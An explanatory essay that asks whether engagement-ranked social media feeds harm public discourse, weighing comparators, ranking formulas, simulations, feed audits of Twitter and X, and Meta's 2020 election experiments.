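# Do social media recommendation feeds harm public discourse on balance, and compared with what?

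## What the question asks and what a platform should be compared with

A recommendation feed is a personalized stream of posts that software selects and orders, often including posts from accounts the user does not follow. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X all have one, and they rely heavily on engagement ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, like, reply, share or keep watching. Critics say this design has made public discourse more hostile, more polarized and less well informed. Defenders say feeds bring news and a political voice to people who had little of either, and that an unsorted stream would be worse.

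Some of this disagreement is about facts, but a good part of it comes from people comparing the platforms with different things. One critic is thinking of Facebook with a simpler feed, another of a country where nobody uses Facebook, and a defender may be thinking of the rival company that would have taken its place.

### From profile pages to recommended posts

Facebook had no feed when it opened in 2004. It was a collection of profile pages, and users had to visit a friend's page to see what the friend had posted, according to *In Defense of Algorithms*, an essay in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*. In September 2006 the company introduced News Feed, a home page that gathered friends' updates into one list. Many users complained at first that it was intrusive.

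A chronological feed shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first. This was the usual format for years. *Distinguishing between Personal Preferences and Social Influence in Online Activity Feeds* (2016) describes it as close to what users saw on Last.fm, Goodreads and Flickr, while Facebook sometimes mixed in the actions of friends of friends.

Facebook moved away from chronological order in stages. By 2010 it was scoring posts by type, age and the user's closeness to the author, and Reason magazine dates the broad switch to 2013. Twitter made a ranked timeline its default in 2016. Reason attributes the change to volume, since an average Facebook user had well over a thousand updates waiting, and somebody or something had to sort them. Räsänen, Lehtonen and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms and Democracy*, a study for the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, emphasize advertising, which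 pays a company for holding attention. The two explanations are compatible, since a feed that is easier to use also keeps people on it for longer.

Early ranking on Facebook and Twitter mostly rearranged posts from accounts the user had chosen. TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance launched abroad in 2017, instead opens on a stream of videos that software picks largely from strangers, so a new user can find plenty to watch without following anyone. Facebook and Instagram have since added many recommended posts of their own. In a commentary printed with the Sitra study, Paula Gori of the European Digital Media Observatory objects that citizens now see content "they have neither requested nor expressed interest in". *Social Media Platform Use Around the World* (Fagan, 2026), which presents a survey for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, reports that Facebook is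 still the most used platform in most places, followed by Instagram.

Other designs are still in use. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, keeps every feed chronological except one for exploring. Eight of the eleven users interviewed for *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025) liked this because they could see how it worked, but participants also wanted some algorithmic help catching up after time away. Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, lets anyone build a feed for others to use. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024) reports that people had built tens of thousands of them.

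### Five things to measure

Public discourse is how citizens learn about, discuss and act on public matters. European Union law treats risks to "civic discourse" as something large platforms have to assess, but a researcher needs something narrower to count. Most of the research deals with one or more of five outcomes:

- Knowledge is whether people can answer questions about current events and tell true reports from false ones.
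- Hostility is the amount of insult, threat and contempt in what people write and read.
- Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.
- Perception of others is how accurately people judge what their opponents believe, or how common extreme opinions are.
- Participation covers voting, protesting, attending meetings and joining in discussion.

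One of the five can improve while another gets worse. Videos of a police beating, for example, may bring people out to a demonstration and also make them angrier at their neighbours. The five also don't cover everything people dislike about feeds. Räsänen and colleagues report that half of the 3,063 young adults surveyed in Finland, France and Romania said that political and social discussions on social media left them disappointed, afraid, angry or sad. Those feelings matter for their well-being, but a person can be sad about the news and still be well informed and civil.

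Survey researchers usually measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer. They ask people to rate a group from 0, very cold, to 100, very warm, with 50 as neutral. A Democrat who gives Democrats 80 and Republicans 20 has a gap of 60 points. If she later gives Republicans 25 and still gives Democrats 80, her gap has fallen to 55. (It would also fall to 55 if she cooled towards her own party by five points, which few people would call progress.)

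A quiz score and a thermometer gap are on different scales, so researchers often convert both into standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much people differ on an outcome. On many outcomes, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. If people average 6 out of 10 on a news quiz, with a standard deviation of 2, a new feed that raises the average to 6.2 has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Nobody would notice that effect in a single reader. It might still matter across a whole electorate, but converting it to standard deviations doesn't show whether it does.

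### Net effect

The net effect of a platform is the value of the world with the platform minus the value of the comparator world, the comparator being whatever alternative one has chosen:

net effect = V(world with the platform) − V(comparator world)

V stands for how well public discourse goes, counting both benefits and harms. A negative result means net harm. A list of good or bad things that happened on Facebook cannot establish net benefit or harm, however long it is, because some of them would have happened in the comparator world too.

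If two people compare a platform with different alternatives, A and B, their results differ by V(B) − V(A), because the value of the world with the platform cancels out. They can therefore agree about everything that happens on the platform and still disagree about whether it does harm.

V combines five outcomes into a single number, but there is no agreed rate for weighing, say, a point of knowledge against a point of warmth. This does not matter when all the outcomes move in the same direction. When they conflict, someone has to make a judgment, which cannot rest on data alone, about which outcomes count for more.

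### Four comparators

A feed can be compared with **another feed on the same platform**, keeping the company, users and posts the same and changing only the selection or order. This is the natural comparison for an engineer or a regulator, and it isolates the feed from everything else about social media. But there are many possible alternative feeds, and a chronological one is not neutral. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed as giving each followed account attention in proportion to how much it posts, so an account that posts twenty times a day gets ten times the exposure of one that posts twice. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) argues that newest-first order pushes good posts down as fast as bad ones, while ranking by popularity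 lets posts that caught on early crowd out the rest.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, went further in a television interview that Reason quotes. He said people would see more hate speech and misinformation without the ranking software, because it pushes such posts down. Clegg was defending his employer's product, and his claim depends on what the company switches off. A platform could list posts by time and still hide the ones its filters flag. But he was right that "turn off the algorithm" describes several different feeds.

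One possible comparison is **one person without the platform**, where a single user leaves and everybody else stays. This comparison matters to someone deciding whether to delete an account, and researchers can study it by paying people to leave for a while. It misses spillovers, the effects of one person's use on other people. Someone who quits Facebook still has friends who repeat what they read there and still votes for politicians who campaign there. If the platform has made politics worse for everyone, quitting alone will not help much, and a study of quitters will understate the harm. Such a study can also overstate the platform's benefits, because a lone quitter may lose touch with local news that neighbours share only on Facebook, whereas if all of them left they might go back to a newsletter.

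A platform can be compared with **a whole society without it**, where everyone leaves at once or the platform never arrives. This comparison includes spillovers between people. It also includes substitution, meaning what people do with the time instead, which might be watching television, using group chats, or something unrelated to politics. Nobody can randomly assign countries to go without a platform, so researchers have to look for natural experiments, such as a staggered launch or a government ban, and then argue about whether the places they compare were similar to begin with.

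A society with the platform can be compared with **a society with whatever would have replaced it**. If Facebook had never existed, another social network would probably have taken much of its audience before long. That network might have been gentler, or it might have used the same ranking and sold the same advertisements. This comparison is the most direct way to judge what a founder or company changed by acting. It is also the hardest to study, because the replacement was never built. A ban gives only partial evidence, because people who lose an app for a month turn to what already exists, whereas without the company, others would have had years to build something new.

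An invented example shows how the choice of comparison can change the verdict on a platform. A town is arguing over the closure of a school, mostly on one platform with a ranked feed, and 30 of every 100 comments that residents read are abusive. With a chronological feed, the figure would be 20. If the platform had never existed, the town would have used a rival with the same kind of ranking, and the figure would again be 30. The platform therefore adds 10 abusive comments per hundred compared with a chronological feed, but none compared with the rival. If the town had no social media at all, residents would read no abusive comments online, but only 8 in 100 would hear about the public meeting and go, instead of 12. Compared with having no social media, the platform does worse on hostility and better on participation, so the verdict depends on how much a resident values each.

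Real policies differ in the same way. Australia has barred children under 16 from social media and has also proposed rules that would let users opt out of recommended feeds. The opt-out is based on the assumption that the same platforms would do less harm with another feed, and the ban on the assumption that children under 16 are better off without the platforms. Evidence for one assumption is not necessarily evidence for the other.

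### What the public thinks

Many people already think social media harms democracy. In October 2026 Pew published a survey of more than 45,000 people in 37 countries. *Americans Are Negative About Social Media's Impact on Democracy* (Fagan, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults said social media was harming their democracy. The share calling it bad for democracy had risen in 16 of the 26 countries with earlier figures, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Social media harms democracy by spreading rumours, survey shows* (2026). People in richer countries such as Canada and Britain were more negative than people in Ghana, Kenya or Nigeria.

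This is a marked change of mood outside the United States. When Pew surveyed 19 advanced economies in 2022, a median of 57% said social media was more of a good thing for democracy, and 35% said it was a bad thing (PBS, *Social Media Seen as Mostly Good for Democracy Across Many Nations*, 2022). Americans were outliers then, and the same share of them, 64%, called it bad for democracy (Good Faith Media, *U.S. Majority Says Social Media Bad for Democracy, Uncertain of Religious Impact*, 2022).

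The answers are more mixed than the headline number. Most respondents in 2026 thought social media leads to manipulation and division, but most also thought it informs people and gives them a voice in politics (Fagan, 2026, *Across the Globe, People Increasingly Say Social Media Is Harming Democracy*).

Opinion on this scale is a good reason to investigate, but it cannot show what social media caused. Respondents asked whether social media is good or bad for democracy cannot observe how their country would have fared without it, so each has to imagine the alternative. A Nigerian may be comparing it with the press and broadcasters that came before, and a Canadian with a remembered time of calmer politics. These comparisons are a guess, but they would produce a gap between rich and poor countries even if the platforms had identical effects in both. "Social media" is also broader than recommendation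 feeds, since many people would include WhatsApp, which is mainly a messaging service.

People who distrust the platforms may also distrust what might replace them. Pew found that about seven in ten Americans think social media companies have too much power in politics, and 55% think the same of news outlets (St. Aubin, 2026, *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much*).

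Surveys that ask people about their own habits have the same problem. The polling company Gallup and the Kettering Foundation surveyed 20,338 American adults in the summer of 2025. Heavy users of social media were less positive about democracy than light users, but more likely to believe that ordinary citizens can influence what happens in the country, according to Axios' *Super scrollers sour on democracy* (2026). Social media may have made heavy users less positive about democracy, but it is just as possible that people who were already fed up with politics spend more time online complaining about it, or that social media use and views of democracy are both related to age.

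Records of what people click have a related weakness, which *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021) explains. A recommender system, the software that fills a feed, learns from a user's behaviour, but that behaviour is partly a response to what the system showed earlier. Someone who watches ten angry videos may like angry videos, or may have been shown little else. Knott and colleagues argue that researchers have to give different versions of the system to different groups of users and compare the results to separate these two explanations. Platform companies already run such tests routinely, though mainly to measure engagement.

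## Whether engagement ranking favours divisive posts, in models and feed audits

Ranking software can promote angry posts without being designed to, if people react strongly to anger and the company gives those reactions a lot of weight. Whether this happens on a real platform depends on how strong the reactions are and how much weight they get. Some researchers have studied this by building models of feeds, and others have audited what real feeds display.

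### How a post gets its score

X (Twitter until July 2023) is a useful example because it published a large update of the code behind its For You feed in August 2026, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* (2026). JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, describes the steps. The software first gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A model then predicts how likely the user is to do each of about sixty things with each post, such as like it, reply to it, copy the link, mute the author or report it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight the company chose, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. After some adjustments, such as cutting the scores of posts from strangers by a quarter, it shows the user 35 posts.

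As a formula:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is the weight of that reaction.

In an invented example with only two reactions, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. The model predicts that a user has a 10% chance of liking a calm post about a school budget and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. For a hostile post about the same budget, it predicts a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply.

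- Calm post: (1 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.005) = 0.15
- Hostile post: (1 × 0.04) + (10 × 0.03) = 0.34

The hostile post ranks first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it as the calm one. Nearly all of its score comes from replies, and the formula counts furious and grateful replies equally. If replies had a weight of 1, the calm post would rank first, with a score of 0.105 against 0.07. The hostile post ranks first once the reply weight exceeds 2.4.

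In X's August code, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5, the same ratio as in the example. But the formula also had negative weights, including −234 for a report, 468 times the size of a like's. If the model predicted a one-in-a-thousand chance that this user would report the hostile post, the post would lose about 0.47 on the example's scale and score below zero, far below the calm one. So a formula that rewards replies can still rank hostile posts low if people report them often enough and the model predicts those reports.

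The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions, so they don't directly show what the company cares about. JOPR points out that a rare action needs a large weight to affect the total at all. The weights also keep changing. When Twitter first published them in 2023, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from New York University's CSMaP research centre. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026), one user's running commentary on the code, puts the weight of a like at 0.708 by about the end of November 2026.

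After the 2023 release, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described a more basic obstacle to settling the matter by reading code. The probabilities, he explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, come from models that the company trained on its users' behaviour, and it can't release those models without violating the users' privacy. An outsider who has every weight therefore still can't tell which posts rise.

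### What authors learn from their reach

Authors also respond to how many people their posts reach, which the example leaves out. If the same town councillor wrote both posts and the hostile one reached five times as many people, she may, consciously or not, write more like it. Even if no author changes style, those who were already hostile gain followers, and some of the calm ones lose interest and post less. Either way, the software has more hostile posts to choose from the next time it gathers candidates. People with a chronological feed see the change too, because they follow some of the same authors.

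*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), an audit of Twitter before it became X, compares how often accounts appeared in users' ranked and chronological feeds. The accounts that gained exposure from ranking seem to have been provocateurs and influencer types. Right-leaning accounts gained exposure and left-leaning ones lost it, whether the user was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent.

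That is evidence of an incentive, which is weaker than evidence that people who post respond to it. X appears to think they do. According to Mick's reading of the code, X now labels posts that push people to reply, and it describes the label as meaning that predicted replies no longer count towards such a post's rank. Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force, but X would have little reason to write it if nobody was writing posts just to get replies.

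### Two models of how divisive posts rise

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small model of how readers and a ranking influence each other, then ran it with real people. In the model, readers arrive one at a time at a list of ten news articles about a single event, from outlets that range from extreme left to extreme right. Each reader clicks on one article and may then like or share it. A click gives the article one point, and articles with more points move up the list for the next reader.

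The researchers could vary two settings. One is the number of extra points an article gets for a like or share, from none to 100. The other is how personalized the ranking is. At zero, everybody sees the same list, and at the maximum, left, centre and right readers each have their own list, which only readers in that group can affect.

In the model, readers click more often near the top of a list and prefer articles from their own side, and people with extreme views like and share more than moderates do. The researchers tested these three assumptions on 432 Americans, who saw randomly ordered lists of articles on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Moving an article up one place made a click about 9% more likely. People at the two extremes chose articles matching their own stance about one and a half times as often as chance would predict, and centrists about twice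 as often. After reading, roughly half of the people at either extreme said they would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of everyone else.

A further 1,534 people used lists that changed as others clicked. Some lists ranked articles by clicks alone and were the same for everyone, while the rest had both settings at the maximum. On the latter, left- and right-leaning readers clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, and clicks on centrist articles fell by about 15–20%. Centrist readers' behaviour did not change much.

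This is good evidence that the loop can work with real people as well as in models. But because D'Ignazi and colleagues varied both factors together, their experiment can't show how much of the effect came from rewarding likes and shares and how much from splitting the audience. They separated the two only in simulations, where personalization had the stronger effect. They also ran just three lists for each topic and setting, which is too few for a significant result if each list counts as one observation.

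The "neutral" list was itself a popularity ranking, and centrist articles did best under it, with an average position of 2.4 out of 10. The experiment therefore compares two ways of counting engagement and does not include a chronological feed. It suggests that a platform could keep ranking by popularity and get more moderate results by counting everyone's clicks equally. The researchers see Facebook's 2018 change to its weights as a move in the opposite direction.

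Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, were much more pessimistic about changing the ranking. They simulated a platform with 500 users, each played by a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each user had a persona based on a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters. Users could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. Each timeline had ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five from accounts they didn't. Posts with many reposts were more likely to appear in the second group.

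After 10,000 steps the platform had developed three familiar faults:

- Users mostly followed their own side. The average score on an index that runs from −1 (no follows across party lines) to 1 (only such follows) was −0.84, which means that about 92 of every 100 follows stayed within a party.
- A small elite had most of the audience. The top 10% of users held 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts got 90% of reposts.
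- More partisan users had slightly more followers and reposts. The correlations were only 0.11 and 0.09, so this fault was a faint one.

In Larooij and Törnberg's main model, half of each timeline favoured popular posts, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. Their description of these faults as arising without recommendation algorithms is therefore too strong for that model. A better test is the version in which they replaced the popular posts with strangers' newest posts. Attention then spread much more evenly, and the most-followed user averaged 56 followers instead of 203. But users kept to their own side as much as before, and the link between partisanship and reach became stronger. Larooij and Törnberg speculate that extreme posts may stand out more when nothing filters the rest. They also tried favouring posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning. This weakened the link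 between partisanship and reach and slightly increased follows across party lines, but it concentrated attention on fewer posts.

Their explanation is that reposts build the network. Even without ranking software, people repost what provokes them, their followers discover new accounts through those reposts, and those accounts determine what the followers see next.

How much to trust the simulation's results depends on whether a language model playing a Republican plumber behaves like one. If it makes him more partisan than real Republican plumbers are, that exaggeration will lead the simulated users to sort themselves into camps. Two other language models produced the same patterns, but they could exaggerate partisanship too. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports a simulation with 13,835 such agents, in which the results of adding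 verified news to feeds mostly pointed in the same direction as those of a comparable study with human subjects. This is somewhat encouraging, but it only checks whether people engage with news and doesn't test how a whole network of followers grows. Larooij and Törnberg call their own results a starting point.

The two models conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they address different questions. D'Ignazi and colleagues modelled which of a fixed set of articles readers would click on, while Larooij and Törnberg modelled who would end up with an audience as a network grew. Ranking could make a feed more extreme than it would otherwise be on a platform where people were already sorting themselves into camps.

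### What audits of Twitter and X found

An audit records what users' real feeds display and compares it with another feed on the same platform, usually a chronological one.

When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed, which made a very large audit possible. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), some of whom worked at Twitter, used this group to study posts by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. They measured how much further a party's posts reached among users with the ranked timeline than among those with the chronological feed, so an amplification of 100% means double the reach.

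In six of the seven countries, the main party of the right gained more from ranking than the main party of the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to the common belief that ranking favours the extremes. But among American news outlets, ranking amplified partisan sources more than those that one media-rating organization classed as centrist.

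Huszár and colleagues did not measure the tone of posts. Neither a tilt to the right nor a party's position shows whether posts are divisive, because moderate and radical politicians alike can write both vicious and mundane posts. They also note that users in the chronological group still saw posts that others had found through ranking and shared, so the comparison probably understates the effect of ranking.

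In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (2023, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues did look at tone. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets of each user's ranked timeline. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet.

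| What the users judged | Ranked timeline compared with chronological, in SD |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's feeling towards the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling towards their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

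In the ranked timeline, 46% of political tweets expressed hostility towards the other side, against 38% in the chronological one. For anger, the figures were 62% and 52%. These are real differences, and labels from the language model GPT-4 agreed with the users' own. But switching to the chronological timeline would have left most of the hostility in place, because it came from the people users followed.

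Users rated tweets from Twitter's ranked timeline only slightly higher overall than those from the chronological timeline, and they liked the ranked timeline's political tweets less. This is perhaps the more damaging result for Twitter, because it means the ranking did not simply give people the political tweets they wanted, at least judging by their survey answers.

Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each user's twenty or so tweets by what the user had said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile. But this was almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People seem to dislike hostility mainly when they are the target. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user, half of them picked by Twitter's software, so a platform with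 millions of posts might find civil disagreement that people would welcome.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and it came from an online site where people do small jobs for pay. The ranked timeline could also include strangers' tweets, which the chronological one left out, so the study tests how Twitter selects posts as well as how it orders them. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) lists several other audits with similar findings in its literature review, including one by Bouchaud and colleagues that found the timeline favoured emotionally charged and toxic content.

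The most recent large audit is Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and gave them a standard psychological questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tolerance, tradition and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from each user's For You feed and from the feed of accounts they followed, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The researchers then scored each post for the values it expressed.

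Followed accounts generally matched the user's values, but the For You feed was more likely to promote posts that clashed with them, according to Stanford's summary, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*. A possible explanation is that people mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with but often replied to posts they objected to. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet X's software seemed to learn more from them than from likes. This is a real case of the earlier invented example, except that the posts clash with the reader's values and need not be hostile. Even a polite post about obeying the rules can do this.

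The researchers write in Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* that the clash was more than four times larger for Democrats than for Republicans. They attribute this to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to, which gives the loop more objecting replies to act on. Epstein was more cautious with 404 Media, saying that X might simply have more right-wing content and that he did not want to speculate too much. The study can't rule this out because it is observational, and nobody changed the weight of replies for some users to see how their feeds would change.

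X has since changed the weight it gives to predicted replies for all users. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, confirmed in August 2026 that predicted replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", his term for posts that provoke people into responding. He said X had boosted their weight fifteenfold for friends' posts and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. According to JOPR, the published code shows a smaller change, adding 15 to the usual weight of 5 for original posts by people who follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large. If Bier is even roughly right about the drop in ragebait, the feed that Epstein and colleagues described no longer exists. The drop would also show that the problem came from a setting X could change, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is built into social media.

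Two related studies support the finding that engagement is a poor guide to what people say they want. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose which values their feed should favour, and the resulting order did not correlate with that of their engagement feed. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished posts that attract engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first. However, people may describe better taste to a researcher than they really have. If someone asks for balanced news and then spends the evening arguing with strangers, it isn't obvious that the survey answer reflects their true preference.

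### How many people see the worst of it

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in their *Nature* review, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, that most people see very little false or extremist content, and that those who see a lot of it have usually gone looking for it.

A small share of users accounted for most of the measured exposure to dubious websites and extremist channels. Around the 2016 US election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. In the second half of 2020, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels, and only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to videos from such channels. Large totals can also mislead. Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls may have reached 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but these posts made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw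 in their news feeds.

This is a strong reply to the claim that ranking shows the average user lies and extremism, but a weaker one to Milli and colleagues, because Budak and colleagues list divisive content as a separate harm that they do not cover. A tweet calling the other party a disgrace is usually neither false nor extremist. Users judged that such hostility appeared in over a third of the political tweets they would have seen in either timeline, so exposure to it is not limited to a fringe.

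The argument about demand also depends on what counts as wanting something. If following an account shows demand, Milli and colleagues have already allowed for it, because their chronological timeline came from followed accounts and the posts in the ranked one were still angrier. Counting replies as demand would imply that X's users wanted posts that offended them. Budak and colleagues' case is strongest on YouTube, where many viewers of extremist channels had subscribed or arrived by links from other sites. Subscribing to a channel is a much clearer choice than replying angrily to a post that software selected. Budak and colleagues also warn that most of their evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe, and that exposure may well be higher in countries where platforms spend less on moderation.

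The psychologist Jay Van Bavel argues in *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026) that platforms amplify a small number of extreme voices, who come to dominate the discussion and mislead everyone else about what the public thinks. On this view, ordinary users can be worse off even if they believe nothing false about vaccines or elections, because they come away with a false idea of what other people think.

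Suppose five people in a town of a hundred write half of all the comments about the school closure, and all five are furious. A resident who takes the comments as a sample of local opinion will think at least half the town is furious, when the true figure might be one in ten. A handful of authors can reach everybody, so this can happen even if a small group of readers sees most of the extremist material, a pattern that reassures Budak and colleagues. But if most people rarely see extremist material, as Budak and colleagues report, the distortion has to come mainly from the ordinary partisan anger that Milli and colleagues measured.

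It's also unclear how much of the distortion is due to ranking. People with strong opinions post more under any system, and a chronological feed shows everything they write. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, the most partisan users gained influence when the feed showed the newest posts instead of popular ones. But the audit of Twitter accounts suggests that ranking made provocateurs more visible. To find out whether either feed misleads people, researchers would have to ask users what they think their opponents believe and compare the answers with what those opponents say in surveys.

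### From the screen to the person

Audits record what a feed displays, so they can't show how those posts affect people. Milli and colleagues came closest to measuring this by asking users how they felt about the other side after each tweet. But someone who has just read an insult from the other side is likely to answer coldly, and may forget the insult within hours. Some users will scroll past a hostile post, some already agreed with it, and a few may be embarrassed enough to think less of their own party.

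Audits may also understate ranking's effect on posts. Their chronological feeds contain posts by people who have spent years learning what gets reach, and users may have discovered those accounts through the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues acknowledge both problems. If ranking has made the whole supply of posts angrier, a comparison of two feeds drawn from that supply will miss most of the change. Even so, a reader who treats an audit as a measure of changed minds may overestimate ranking's effect on people.

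## Experiments that switch the ranked feed on or off

Researchers can test whether a feed changes people by giving randomly chosen users a different one and surveying everyone some weeks later. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so a later difference in their answers probably comes from the feed. These experiments compare the ranked feed with a chronological feed on the same platform or, in some cases, with a ranked feed that has one element removed. Only the participants' feeds change, so their friends and the politicians and journalists they follow carry on as before.

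### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest experiments of this kind took place on Facebook and Instagram around the US presidential election of November 2020. Meta, which owns both platforms, ran them with outside academics. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that about 194,000 Facebook users, 1.3% of those who saw an invitation at the top of their feeds, agreed to take part. The altered feeds ran from late September to late December, and participants answered surveys before and after election day.

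The academics took no money from Meta, and the company could not block results it disliked. Michael Wagner, a professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the popular demand to "turn off the algorithm" by giving some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and leaving others on the ranked one. The chronological group spent much less time on both platforms, and some of that time went to TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, posts from sources on the user's own political side fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, and posts from the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%, so a larger share came from sources in the middle. Uncivil content fell by almost half, but content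 from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Nick Clegg had warned that people would see more hate speech and misinformation without ranking. These results support him on misinformation but not on hate speech, if slurs and incivility are a fair stand-in for hate speech.

After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge or turnout.

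Another experiment in the project removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. These users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but they were no less polarized. They also knew less about recent news, although it is less certain that this would hold for Facebook users in general. Resharing seems to spread real news as well as unreliable news. Larooij and Törnberg argued that reposts sorted their simulated users into camps, but this experiment can't test that idea because the participants had built their networks years before it removed the reshares.

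Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tried to weaken echo chambers in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. For about half of them, the researchers pushed down every post from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what these users saw, or from about 143 a day to 92. Posts from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and posts from sources with no clear leaning made up the rest of the difference. Users also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, as if to compensate for seeing fewer.

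The researchers measured eight attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The samples were large enough for the researchers to rule out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them, so finding no effect is stronger evidence here than it would be in a small study.

The project was still producing results like these in 2026. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, removed posts from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. Exposure to such sources fell by about 70% and none of ten outcomes on either platform moved, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu.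 *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports no detectable effects from removing political ads for six weeks before the election. (The project also paid some users to leave the platforms altogether, which is a different comparison.)

There are fairly ordinary reasons why the experiments changed so little. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw. Rizoiu points out that removing untrustworthy sources took away about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day. People had also formed their attitudes over decades. Nyhan and colleagues add that persuasion is hard at any time and may be especially hard during a bitter presidential campaign.

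The experiments also share a weakness with the audits, because participants with a chronological feed still read posts by people who write for the ranked feed everyone else uses. Milli and colleagues raise this objection to Guess and colleagues' experiment, but it would apply to any study that changes the feed only for its participants, including those that do find effects.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

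Meta changed the comparison feed during these experiments. Around the election, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, partly to stop false claims of voter fraud from spreading. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argue that readers of Guess and colleagues' paper may have wrongly concluded that Facebook's normal ranking holds back misinformation.

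Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Facebook data to count views of more than a thousand news outlets. From election day until early March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of those views was about 24% lower than before. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so the emergency measures might explain much of that gap.

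As a rough calculation, if the chronological feed held 100 untrustworthy posts, the ranked feed held about 59. Without the measures' 24% cut, the ranked feed would have held about 78, which is 22% less than the chronological feed instead of 41% less. This assumes that the cut lasted throughout the experiment, although it covered only a little over half of it, and that it didn't affect the chronological feed. On the other hand, Bagchi and colleagues note that election misinformation may have surged in those weeks, in which case the measures did more than the 24% suggests. They also counted links to news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by repeat offenders. Ranking probably reduced untrustworthy content somewhat, but nobody outside Meta can say by how much in an ordinary month.

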